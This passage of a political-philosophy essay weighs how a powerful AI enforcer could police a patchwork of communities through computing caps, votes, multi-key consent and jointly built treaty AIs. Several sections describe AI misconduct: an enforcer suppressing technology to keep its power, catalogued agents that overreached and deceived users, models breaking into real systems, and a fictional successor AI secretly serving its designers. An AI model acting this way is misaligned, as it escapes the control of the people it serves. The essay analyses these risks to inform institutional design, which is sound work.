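This arrangement would not help a community that wants to enhance its members' minds with implants or edited genes, because the capability would be inside the members. If part of a member's mind ran in the enforcer's data centre, the enforcer could switch that part off. Inspectors would have to test people instead of counting chips, and the cap would have to keep applying to anyone who moved to another community. The timing of the cap would also matter, because reducing a mind that is already over the limit is closer to assault than to confiscating the biologists' chips.

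An average can hide such differences. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction need not judge every borderline case perfectly, as long as it stops the egregious ones and interferes with very few normal activities. But an enforcer that restricted 1% of what people do across a thousand communities of equal size could be restricting 1% of activity in each community, or all activity in ten of them and none in the rest.

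Whether such a framework is neutral depends on what neutrality means. Few rules affect everyone equally. The ban on invasion, for example, takes away a warrior community's main pursuit but nothing that pacifists want to do. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagines a society in which only men commit rape and only women suffer it. A law against rape benefits women more, but he thinks it would be absurd for potential rapists to call the law biased, because there is an independent reason for it. By that standard, a computing cap is neutral as long as the reason for it is danger and not a low opinion of science. The enforcer would also have to restrict monks if their practices posed the same danger.

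But different rules could make everyone equally safe, so the danger alone doesn't determine which rule to use. The enforcer might cap computers tightly and inspect rarely, or allow large computers and inspect constantly. The biologists would prefer the inspections, while a secretive religious order would prefer the tight cap. Whoever picks one rule for everybody is deciding whose way of life will be disrupted more. The enforcer could avoid much of this unfairness by letting each community choose between the two rules.

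Nozick's own ideal demands more than neutral reasons. As Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*, a community counts as utopian if no member can imagine another community that they would rather join and think would be stable. Members must stay because they can't think of anything better, not because moving is too expensive or they are being coerced. A framework is a "meta-utopia" only if every community in it passes this test. The monks' community passes, but the biologists' fails because they can easily imagine a better one, their own with a bigger computer, which the enforcer forbids.

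A defender of caps could answer that Bader holds circumstances fixed when judging institutions. If large private computers would lead to war in the real world, it is unfair to compare the capped community with one in a world where such computers are harmless. This is a good answer to people who want no caps at all, but it doesn't quite answer biologists who want an exemption for themselves while everyone else stays capped. The enforcer might safely exempt one community, but not every community that would ask, so it would have to refuse some people a better life that it could have given them.

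Caps also limit Nozick's search for better ways to live, which Bader compares to John Stuart Mill's experiments in living. A capped patchwork could try many forms of marriage, property and worship, but nobody would learn whether people with greatly enhanced minds live better. Even people who would never have joined such an experiment would lose the chance to learn from it.

Trade could even out the burden, and both the monks and the biologists would gain if the monks could sell the biologists their unused allowance. But computing power would become concentrated in the communities that wanted it most. Suppose a thousand communities may each have one unit of computing power and the enforcer has 2,000. If 400 communities each sold nine-tenths of their allowance to a single buyer, that buyer would have 361 units. The enforcer would then have only about 5.5 times as much computing power as the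 strongest community, down from 2,000 times.

### Will the list of powers stay short?

The enforcer's main power is to stop communities from attacking each other, and dual-use capability could greatly expand what that power covers without formally adding a new one. A community can attack with a pathogen, so the enforcer has to watch laboratories, and then the companies that make DNA to order and the software that designs it. If a clever student could do the work at home, the enforcer may also have to watch what schools teach.

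Something similar happened in the United States, where the constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. In 1942 the Supreme Court allowed the government to penalise Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his quota, even if he meant to use the extra wheat on his own farm. The court reasoned that many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market. An enforcer trying to prevent coalitions could apply the same reasoning to a computer too small to matter by itself.

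*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 blog essay about Alexander's UniGov, blames the growth of central power on politicians who add unrelated goals. It praises the International Atomic Energy Agency for sticking mostly to nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It predicts that if activists used the agency to promote gay rights in Iran, the agency's credibility would collapse and Iran would get the bomb. The essay argues that the more urgently people need a central authority, the more narrowly they should define its job. This is sensible, but it wouldn't have helped Filburn, because the power used to regulate his farm was already limited to commerce.

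An AI enforcer might resist temptation better than Congress, because it need not have a career to advance or voters to please. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that a libertarian group might want to use such technology to create very long-lasting constraints against interfering with people's freedom. The founders would still have to write those constraints. A list of particular pathogens and chips would become obsolete as new ones were invented, while an instruction to prevent whatever is dangerous would expand the enforcer's powers with every invention. As a compromise, the enforcer could propose new caps, which would need the communities' approval and would lapse after twenty years unless the communities renewed them. Without a rule like this, adding one cap a decade would leave a hundred caps after a thousand years.

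The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia*, examines Nozick's claim that the framework for utopia is equivalent to the minimal state. According to a critical review by Mark Friedman, *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, Kukathas rejects the claim because he thinks a state can never be merely a framework. It has to decide how easy it should be to leave a community, and may decide badly. It offers its own way of life, and it can tax people and reorganise society in its own interests. Taxes could also destroy communities that produce little surplus, including the monks, whom the cap spared. If the monks produce 100 a year and need 95 to live on, a 10% tax to pay for inspecting biologists would leave them with 90, and the monastery would close.

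Friedman replies that Kukathas has misunderstood the argument. Nozick claimed that a minimal state could arise from anarchy without violating anybody's rights, not that it would work better in practice, and he needs only an ideal version of it to be compatible with the framework. In Friedman's view, the bad behaviour of real states no more discredits this ideal than people's injustice discredits the Torah's command to pursue justice. Warren would reject part of this, since he thinks every step of Nozick's justification of the state fails. But even if Friedman is right about Nozick, his reply does little to defend a patchwork with caps. The enforcer's reach grows because harmless and dangerous work use the same tools, so it would grow even if the enforcer were perfectly honest.

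*Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (Kukathas, 2009) describes two societies with which the patchwork can be compared. Both forbid aggression, but in the Federation of Liberty the ban applies only between communities. Outsiders may not force their way into a community to inspect how it treats its members, so some communities might keep slaves, though nobody has to return a slave who escapes. In the Union of Liberty, every community must respect its members' liberty except where they have agreed to give it up. People disagree about what liberty requires, so the union needs a single standard and a central court with the final say. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to capture that court. He prefers the federation, without much enthusiasm, because he thinks a power established to do good may not do it.

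A patchwork that protects exit is already partly a union, since it enforces one rule inside every community. Caps make it more of a union because the enforcer needs a single definition of a dangerous laboratory. A rich community could gain a great deal by persuading the enforcer that its own laboratory is safe and its rival's is not. An AI might be hard to bribe, but it would still need information, and rich communities could supply more of it than poor ones.

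Some libertarians deny that a central judge is necessary. *A Critical Commentary on Kukathas's 'Two Constructions of Libertarianism'* (2012) calls implausible the argument that a legal monopoly is inevitable, and points to the case for anarchy. Competing courts might well handle contracts, but competing inspectors would have more trouble. If one allowed ten units of computing power and another a hundred, every ambitious community would sign up with the lenient one. Kukathas's federation would avoid the central judge, but it could do very little about a community secretly preparing a plague.

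### Freedom by permission

Even if the list stays short, the caps are mild and the enforcer leaves everyone in peace, the communities might still be unfree on the view that Philip Pettit (2016) defends in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*. For Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, freedom is non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. This is stricter than the common view that a person is free as long as nobody interferes. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, gives the example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse isn't free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

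Pettit applies the same ideal to whole peoples. Their own governments should not dominate them, and neither should other states, multinational companies or international agencies. An enforcer would be an international agency with far more power than any that exists today, so a community that cared about this kind of freedom would have reason to object to it even after a century of perfect peace.

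It is less clear which communities could make the complaint. *The Domination of States* (2016) reports Pettit's view that only states that represent their people have a valid claim not to be dominated from outside. In a patchwork, this would exclude a theocracy run by unelected priests. The article argues against the restriction, and a good reason to agree is that denying the priests a say over the enforcer does nothing to help believers who have no say over the priests.

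But republicans think a power does not dominate people if effective rules give them control over how it interferes with them. People in a decent democracy obey some laws they dislike without living at anyone's mercy. Communities could likewise elect a council to set the caps and take the enforcer to court if it went beyond them.

This is the best answer to the complaint, but it works better for the communities as a group than for each one. A community with one vote in a thousand has very little control. If 990 communities have no use for large computers, they may vote to ban them, and the biologists would lose every time. The biologists would need some protection that a majority couldn't remove, such as a court that could strike down any cap stricter than safety requires.

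The communities also need a reason to believe that the enforcer will obey the council and the court. Luck discusses the argument that citizens' ultimate check on a government is their ability to overthrow it, which they would lack against a superintelligent AI. The communities would also lack it against an enforcer with a decisive advantage. But *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution could be stable against revolution and everything else except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. If the enforcer could not refuse to carry out a vote, and the communities could verify this, they would control it even though they could not defeat it. If it could refuse, they would depend on its goodwill. With today's methods, nobody could tell them which kind of enforcer they had.

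Luck's own answer is that some domination is worth accepting. He describes two futures in which decadent humans decide to strike at every alien civilisation that might one day threaten them. In the first, their AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, and concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He compares the AI's power to the power parents have over children, though he isn't confident that a real AI would be a suitable guardian.

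Communities in a patchwork disagree about what the right reasons are, but most could agree on stopping invasions. Luck's argument therefore supports an enforcer that only stops invasions much more strongly than one that steps in whenever it thinks a community is behaving badly.

### When the enforcer's aims conflict

An enforcer could want to respect its members and still be unable to. *AGI and Lock-in* considers an institution that wants to keep its power, obey a population's wishes, and interfere little with that population's beliefs and actions or the technologies that influence them. If a new technology would lead the people to want a different institution, the current one has to put one of these aims below the others.

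New technologies have changed people's values before. The printing press helped spread Protestantism, and farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchies. In a patchwork, a technology for linking minds might spread from the enhancing community to the others. Most people who tried it might come to see separate communities, and the AI enforcer that guards them, as pointless.

If the enforcer then stepped down, the communities that wanted to keep it would lose their protection too. If it refused to go, its members would discover that their vote had never counted for much. Its remaining option would be to restrict the technology before it spread. People would still vote freely for the enforcer, but partly because it had stopped them from becoming people who would vote against it. This is probably the most tempting choice, because there would be no lost election to protest, and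 the enforcer could present the restriction as another safety cap.

The founders could rank the aims in advance. Putting power last would fit the promise of self-government best, but an expansionist community could exploit it. If each community had one vote and a two-thirds majority could dismiss the enforcer, one community out of a thousand could split itself into 1,998 and do so alone. Giving votes by population instead would reward communities that multiplied their citizens, and a fixed list of voters would leave communities founded later with no say.

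The conflict may not last forever. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that inventions will stop upsetting people's values once a society has invented all the major technologies. The paper also mentions halting technological progress much earlier as an extreme way for an institution to keep its values from drifting. Ordinary caps fall between these two cases. They delay technologies that might turn people against the enforcer, but they also prolong the period in which one could arrive.

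### How caps could make communities freer

All these complaints compare a capped community with one that nobody restrains, but without an enforcer the weak would have to worry about the strong. During the Cold War, Finland kept its democracy and market economy, but its politicians and publishers took care not to offend the Soviet Union. By Pettit's standard, a small community with twenty stronger neighbours could be at the mercy of all twenty, even if they were all friendly. An enforcer would reduce that number to one, but that one would be far stronger, and the community couldn't play it off against a rival.

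Protection also leaves communities with more to spend on what they care about. Under Hirshleifer's armed anarchy, with k at ½, each of many communities would keep about 50 of every 100 it produced. Suppose that under an enforcer each community pays 5 in tax and may also lose something to the cap. The monks lose nothing to the cap and keep 95, which is just enough to live on. A farming town that loses 12 to the cap keeps 83. But if the biologists lose the equivalent of 60, they keep only 35, which is less than they would have had for their science under anarchy, assuming they survived it.

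So caps make weak communities freer mainly by restricting strong or fast-growing ones. This is fair when a cap prevents a real threat, because the biologists have no claim to a freedom that puts everyone else at their mercy. This reasoning doesn't justify a cap that is stricter than protection requires or that remains after the danger has passed.

Different kinds of autonomy would fare very differently.

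| Kind of autonomy | What would remain under the caps |
|---|---|
| Religion, property, family life and local law | Nearly all of it, apart from whatever conflicts with the right to leave |
| Privacy | Most of it while only large machines are dangerous, and less as small ones become dangerous too |
| Scientific research | Ordinary research, plus advanced research on the enforcer's machines and terms |
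| Enhancing minds | Only what falls below the cap |
| Self-defence | Some defence against neighbours, but not enough to keep the enforcer out |
| A say over the caps | Whatever the founders build in, if the enforcer cannot override it |

The communities would keep most of the freedoms that Nozick and Alexander wrote about, which mainly concern how people live together. They would lose much of the freedom to become more powerful, and with it some ways of life that nobody has tried yet. Even the monks would give up something, because the cap would also restrict their successors if they turned from prayer to biology.

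## Could communities keep the means to resist without making the patchwork unstable?

Caps would leave the communities unable to fight an enforcer that turned on them, and some founders might find that unacceptable. Those founders could instead let the communities keep enough weapons to overthrow the enforcer together, but not alone. Americans debated a similar arrangement in 1788, while deciding whether to adopt their constitution.

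### Madison's militia

Opponents of the US Constitution feared that the new federal government would crush the states. In *The Federalist 46* (1788), James Madison imagined the worst case, a regular army as large as the country could support and wholly devoted to the federal government. By the best estimates he knew, a country could keep at most one in a hundred of its people under arms, which meant no more than 25,000 to 30,000 soldiers for the United States. They would face a militia of nearly half a million armed citizens, led by officers from their own ranks and directed by state governments they trusted.

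The militia would outnumber the army by about 17 or 20 to one. By Lanchester's square law, each regular would have to be about 280 to 400 times as effective as a militiaman for the two sides to be evenly matched. The law overstates the militia's strength, because the militia could never have gathered in one place, but the militia had a large margin.

Madison did not expect matters to go that far. People could refuse to cooperate with federal officers, and state legislatures could obstruct them. An attack on the states' authority would alarm all of them, and they would write to each other and plan resistance. The army would also take time to build. Voters would have to keep electing traitors and paying for the army as it grew, which Madison thought absurd.

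Madison's prediction that Americans would not accept a large permanent army held for about a century and a half, according to *Federalist No. 46*, a commentary on the website of the legal scholar David Kopel. Even today the United States has only about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of its population, well below Madison's ceiling. But weapons have changed, and half a million citizens with rifles could do little against bombers.

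The federal government can also get obedience more gently, by withholding money. According to the commentary, the southern states ended their formal resistance to school desegregation mainly because a 1964 law cut off federal education money to segregated schools, and only slightly because of soldiers. An enforcer that supplied a community's computing power could likewise make it obey by threatening to cut off the supply, and a militia would be no defence against that.

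### A union with divided arms

*The Philadelphian system* (1995), by the political scientist Daniel Deudney, describes the early United States as a "negarchy", a kind of order between anarchy and hierarchy. The union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not a state, but its members had too little autonomy to count as separate countries. This order was meant to protect people from both war between the states and despotism at the centre. Deudney thinks it may hold lessons for the European Union and for the control of nuclear weapons.

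Campbell Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* contrasts Deudney's approach with a "Weberian" school, which insists that only an authoritative world state can remove the danger of nuclear war. Deudney relies on mutual restraint, an internal balance of power and strong institutions for arms control. A patchwork with a dominant enforcer would fit the Weberian view, while one with armed members would be much closer to Deudney's union.

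For free citizens, the American arrangement held off both dangers for more than seventy years. Enslaved people lived under despotism throughout, and state autonomy helped protect slavery. In the winter of 1860–61, seven states seceded after losing a lawful election, before the new president had taken office, and seized federal forts and arsenals. Madison hadn't discussed this use of the members' weapons. He had pictured all the states uniting against an overreaching centre. The regular army had only about 16,000 men. The war to defeat the secession lasted four years and killed around 700,000 people. It ended Deudney's system, because it left the federal government far stronger.

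Unequal growth had been undermining the balance for decades. The North's population grew faster than the South's, and each new western state could tip the Senate. Deudney's notes cite the historian David Potter's paradox that southerners who denied the union was a nation wanted to expand it without limit, while northerners who believed in the nation resisted most expansion. The paradox makes sense if both sides were thinking about future votes. Communities that kept their own weapons would have the same reason to watch each other's growth, even if they all got on well with the enforcer.

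### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

Madison assumed that the states would recognise a common threat. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Barry Weingast treats recognising the threat as the difficult part and models the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, officials respect the limits on their power only if doing so is in their own interest, which it is if they expect enough citizens to act together against a breach.

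Suppose a community of biologists and a community of farmers each have 10 a year, and the enforcer takes 4 from the biologists. Each community that resists loses 1, and resistance works only if both take part. If both resist, each ends up with 9. If the farmers don't, they keep their 10, and the biologists are left with 6, or 5 if they resist alone. The farmers therefore do better this year by not resisting.

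The farmers have a reason to help if they might be next. If the enforcer went on to take 4 from one community or the other at random every year, the farmers would lose 2 a year on average, so giving up 1 to stop it would leave them better off. An enforcer that could predict this would leave both communities alone, and neither would have to give up anything.

But the enforcer could choose a permanent victim and share the proceeds. If it gave the farmers half of what it took from the biologists, the farmers would have 12 a year. Resisting would then leave them 3 worse off in the first year and 2 worse off in each later year. Weingast stresses that such asymmetries are hard for citizens to overcome without central help. A cap on computing creates such an asymmetry without bribery, since it harms the biologists greatly but doesn't affect most of their neighbours.

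Weingast applies his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. Charles II had been able to crush the Whig party because the Tories went along with it. When his brother James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties joined forces to replace him. Parliament then adopted a declaration of things no king might do, so that people could recognise a breach. South Carolina had less success in 1832, when it declared federal tariffs void and raised volunteers to resist them. No other state joined it, and it backed down after Congress authorised force and lowered the tariffs.

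Communities willing to help each other would still have to agree that the enforcer had broken its limits. Suppose ten communities can defeat it if at least seven take part. If each independently has a 60% chance of seeing a new cap as a breach, the chance that at least seven will see it that way is only 38%. If a clear rule raises each community's chance to 95%, the chance of at least seven agreeing rises to 99.9%. In practice a clear rule would help even more, because a community that expected too few others to join would stay out even if it saw the cap as a breach.

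Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that ordinary people can enforce law by punishing offenders together, for example by refusing to deal with them, even when no central authority does so. They need a shared scheme for classifying conduct as punishable or not, and an institution that can say how it applies. The rules must also be stable, open, general and clear. In a patchwork, a court with no soldiers could be that institution, announcing when the enforcer had exceeded its authority.

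Clear rules for caps would be hard to write. Everyone could see whether the enforcer had tightened a cap without a required vote, but experts would have to judge whether a cap was stricter than safety required, and they would disagree. The founders could limit themselves to rules whose violation everyone could see, but an enforcer could then do a lot of harm without breaking any of them, and technical progress would make the rules obsolete.

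### The same weapons can topple a faithful enforcer

Communities strong enough to remove an abusive enforcer could also remove one that had stayed within its limits. Suppose they could always win by acting together, and each year they had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the enforcer had broken its limits. An enforcer that never broke them would then have a 63% chance of being removed within a century. The communities could require stronger evidence before acting, but that would give an abusive enforcer more time to disarm them. An expansionist community could also fake evidence against the enforcer and let the others fight it.

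Federations face a similar problem. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* (De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast, 2007) describes two dangers. If the centre is too strong, it may dominate the members, and if it is too weak, each member will leave the common work to the others until the system falls apart. Reducing one danger increases the other. Russia has experienced both. In the 1990s some of its regions withheld taxes and passed laws that contradicted federal ones. After 2000 Vladimir Putin brought them under control, and a few years later he abolished the election of governors.

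The most promising compromise is an enforcer of moderate strength. If there were a thousand communities of strength 1 and an enforcer of strength 700, a hundred discontented communities would be far too weak to defeat it, but 900 with a shared grievance would have the advantage. The size of the coalition would be evidence that the grievance was real.

This works well only if greater strength is decisive. With k at 4 in the contest success function, the hundred malcontents would win about one time in 2,400, and the 900 would win 73% of the time. With k at 1, the malcontents would win one time in eight, far too often, and the 900 would win only 56% of the time.

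It also depends on the communities staying roughly equal. If one of them grew to a strength of 300, it could replace hundreds of others in a rebellion, and the size of the coalition would no longer show how widespread the grievance was. The enforcer would have to cap the fastest-growing communities, as it would in a disarmed patchwork. It might also have to make peaceful communities, such as the contemplative monks, support armed garrisons they didn't want, because 900 unarmed communities could not restrain it.

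### Why the case is stronger against an AI

Human rulers depend on people who can desert them. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that such dependence can help a ruler. If his supporters could bring him down by abandoning him, they have reason to believe his promises to them and are more willing to fight for him. An AI enforcer with its own machines would have no such supporters to make it keep its promises.

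Madison's limit of one soldier per hundred people would also not apply to an army of machines. That limit exists because other people have to feed and equip the soldiers, while the size of a machine army depends on factories, metal and electricity. Voters could not stop it from growing by refusing to enlist or, if the enforcer owned the factories, by refusing to pay for it.

AI agents in 2026 do not always stay within their instructions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' wishes. In 25 of these, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. A catalogue of known cases cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the two can occur together, which would be the worst combination in an enforcer.

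A different problem arose in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic described in a September 2026 assessment, when its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to conceal anything. The founders of a patchwork could hardly rehearse a war against a thousand communities except in simulation, so they would have to trust the enforcer to tell the real communities from the simulated ones.

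These failures give communities a reason to want their own weapons, but AI would probably run those weapons too. If a thousand communities each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of attacking someone because their AI made a mistake, there would be a 63% chance of at least one such attack in any given year. Most of these attacks would do far less damage than a rogue enforcer could, and a working enforcer could contain them, but one might release a plague. Dividing the weapons would therefore replace one large risk with many risks, most of them smaller.

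### Making obedience the best strategy

An order lasts most easily if nobody gains by breaking its rules. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism* (drafted in 1997, published in 2005), Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast call a federal system self-enforcing if officials at every level have an incentive, other than goodwill or promises, to keep to its terms.

Suppose a community gets 10 a year while it obeys the rules. If it breaks them, it seizes a one-off prize instead of that year's income, then gets 6 a year because the others stop trading with it. If it values each year's income 5% less than the previous year's, obedience is worth 200 to it and the years after a breach are worth 114, so it will obey unless the prize is worth more than 86. But if it grows until it could get 9.5 a year alone, a prize of 20 is enough to tempt it. An order that is stable when the founders sign can therefore become unstable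 a generation later, even if nobody has changed the rules or become less honest.

The patchwork's enforcer has to pass the same test. If no coalition could defeat it and it needed nothing from its members, they could not punish it for a breach. They would be protected only if it didn't want to commit one. Such an enforcer can be trustworthy, but the members cannot make it so by giving it incentives. Founders who want to rely on incentives have to weaken the enforcer or make it depend on the communities. Several proposals attempt this, and others try to make the enforcer unnecessary.

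### Technology that favours defence

Communities would need less protection in a defence-dominant world, where defence has a big advantage over attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in a 2023 essay that people should speed up technologies that help defenders, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software. If an attacker needed ten times a defender's strength to conquer it, a community could ignore a neighbour's growth as long as the neighbour stayed less than ten times as strong. Communities could fend off more attacks themselves, so the enforcer could be smaller and its caps looser.

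The remedy fails if the defences remain unable to stop even one devastating form of attack. Excellent walls and software don't protect against a new pathogen, which a single community could release. Developers also cannot be sure whether a technology will end up favouring attack or defence.

A community that nobody could enter would also keep out the enforcer, which then could not rescue people who wanted to leave. Ramsahoye calls the extreme case "meta-dystopian enclosure", a world of closed communities in which neither people nor ideas can move. AI systems could screen every message at the border, and a community might eventually design its members so that they never wanted to leave. Good and terrible communities would then persist, unable to learn from one another.

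The founders could favour defences that limit harm without closing borders. Vaccines and air filters, for example, protect a town from a plague without keeping out an official who has come to help someone leave. Secure software poses more of a problem, because the measures that keep out a hostile neighbour also keep out the enforcer's inspectors.

### Active shields without a centre

Communities might defend each other without an enforcer. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed active shields, automated defences that would seek out and destroy dangerous machines as an immune system attacks germs. The Foresight Institute, which he helped to found, has since promoted a version that no single party controls. Ramsahoye calls this version "multi-polar active shields" and associates it with the institute's Allison Duettmann. Each community would run part of the system and watch the parts that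 others ran, so they would all resist an attack on any one of them.

Every community would benefit from the shield whether or not it paid for its share. De Figueiredo and Weingast examine this kind of problem with an existing model in which each member can pay 1 a year towards a common good. Each payment produces benefits worth b, spread equally over all the members, and each member values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's. If anyone fails to pay, everyone stops paying forever. When bδ is below 1, cooperation can last only in groups no larger than

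n = b(1 − δ) / (1 − bδ)

If b is 1.04 and δ is 0.95, the limit is four members. If b rises to 1.1, bδ is above 1 and there is no limit. So a thousand communities could maintain a shield if it was clearly worth its cost and they were patient.

However, the model assumes that everyone can see who has paid. In a real shield, a community could save money by quietly letting its sensors fail, and an honest community's sensors might fail by accident. If everyone responded to the first fault by abandoning the shield for good, one broken sensor would end the common defence. The communities could use milder penalties, but they would then need someone to decide who had cheated and how much they owed. De Figueiredo and Weingast think this is a main reason for giving a federation a central authority that can police its members. A shield without a central authority therefore works only if the communities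 can reliably monitor each other's contributions.

They would also have to build shields that could not be used to attack. That would be difficult, since a machine that can find and destroy a neighbour's hidden weapons could probably destroy the neighbour's power stations too.

### An enforcer with several keys

Another approach keeps the enforcer strong but requires several parties to consent before it can act. In a 2025 essay, Buterin suggested fitting large AI computers with a chip that would let them run only while three international bodies renewed their permission every week. Forethought similarly supports shared control of the first project to build artificial general intelligence, because if one of the governments in charge became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

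The number of consents required determines what kind of mistake is likely. Suppose nine key-holders vote independently, and each has a 90% chance of approving a justified action and a 10% chance of approving an unjustified one.

| Approvals needed out of nine | Justified action goes ahead | Unjustified action goes ahead | Key-holders needed to block an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nearly always | 5.3% | 7 |
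| 5 | 99.9% | 0.09% | 5 |
| 7 | 95% | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 9 | 39% | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A simple majority works very well here, but mostly because the key-holders vote independently. If a rich community controlled four of the nine key-holders, it would need only one more vote to approve an unjustified action, and would have a 41% chance of getting it.

Each extra consent the enforcer needs also makes it easier for an aggressor to block action against itself. If the enforcer needed all nine keys, any key-holder could arm, invade a neighbour and refuse to turn its key. The UN Security Council has this weakness. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the next day it vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion. The founders could bar a community from voting on its own case, but its allies could still block the enforcer. Getting consent also takes time, and a community with a pathogen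 might be able to use it before the others agreed.

A sensible compromise is to let the enforcer stop an invasion in progress without consent, but to require consent for new caps, searches and attacks on communities that have not used force. The enforcer could still abuse its power to act without consent, for example by inventing an invasion. Communities could reduce that danger by checking its evidence afterwards and refusing to renew its permission to operate.

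All of this depends on the enforcer being unable to use the keys itself. If it could build machines without the special chips, or deceive the key-holders, the voting rule would make no difference. The key-holders would therefore have to control the factories that made its machines, but that control might make the enforcer easier for a determined coalition to capture.

### A treaty-keeping AI built by rivals

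Rivals could also build the enforcer together. Each side would inspect the training, code and hardware, and the finished AI's only goal would be to enforce their treaty. Wei Dai's proposal for merging AIs relies on the same kind of inspection.

Such an AI is attractive mainly because it might solve the commitment problem. A community that expected to become powerful could help build an AI strong enough to hold the community to its promises, which would give its neighbours less reason to attack while they still could. The founders could all accept the AI if each was satisfied that nobody else had secretly influenced it.

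A jointly built enforcer fails if any builder hides a flaw that the others miss. Suppose each builder has a 5% chance of doing so. With two builders, the chance that at least one does is about 10%, and with ten it is 40%. Adding builders makes the enforcer more representative, and each brings its own inspectors, who may catch what others overlook. But unless the inspections improve enough to compensate, the enforcer becomes less safe as more communities help to build it.

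The builders might also use their own AI systems to check the treaty-keeping AI. AI 2027, a fictional scenario published by a group of forecasters in 2025, includes an ending in which American and Chinese AI systems design a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace. The successor instead serves the systems that designed it, and the people on both sides find out too late. Real builders would need to understand the treaty-keeping AI without relying on systems that have an interest in the outcome, and current methods do not allow this.

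Even an enforcer that upheld the treaty flawlessly would need a decisive advantage over the communities that built it to police them as they grew. Building it together gives communities more reason to trust it, but no more power to remove it than if a single project had built it.

### Votes that do not grow

If a vote controls the enforcer and votes are allocated by population, communities can try to gain control by increasing their populations. Forethought's fixed voting weights would prevent this. A country that created more digital citizens would have to supply their electricity without gaining any influence over the project.

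Forethought doesn't want to give every country an equal vote either. With equal votes, about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States, which would make the scheme look undemocratic and give the United States a reason to stay out. Instead, each country's voting weight would reflect its population at the start and then stay the same.

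Fixed voting weights remove one reward for growth, but communities can still grow. The weights hold only while the strongest member does better by accepting them than by fighting. Suppose a community has 1% of the votes and receives 1% of whatever the patchwork has to share. It then grows until it would have a 40% chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything. It could expect 32% from fighting, so its 1% would no longer keep it loyal. The others could offer it more than its votes entitled it to, but then growth would have increased its influence after all.

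Fixed shares can become badly outdated, as the UN Security Council shows. Its five permanent members still have the vetoes they received in 1945. India has no veto, although its population is about twenty times that of Britain or France, which are both permanent members. The arrangement has survived partly because the council controls so little, and there would be far more to gain from taking over a council that controlled a decisive advantage.

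Forethought recommends that the first arrangement last for a fixed number of years, after which members would have to renegotiate it. It gives the example of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began with interim rules in 1964. Regular renegotiation would keep the voting weights from drifting too far from the real balance of power. But a community could then gain votes at the next round by growing quickly, and members that expected to lose votes would try to delay that round.
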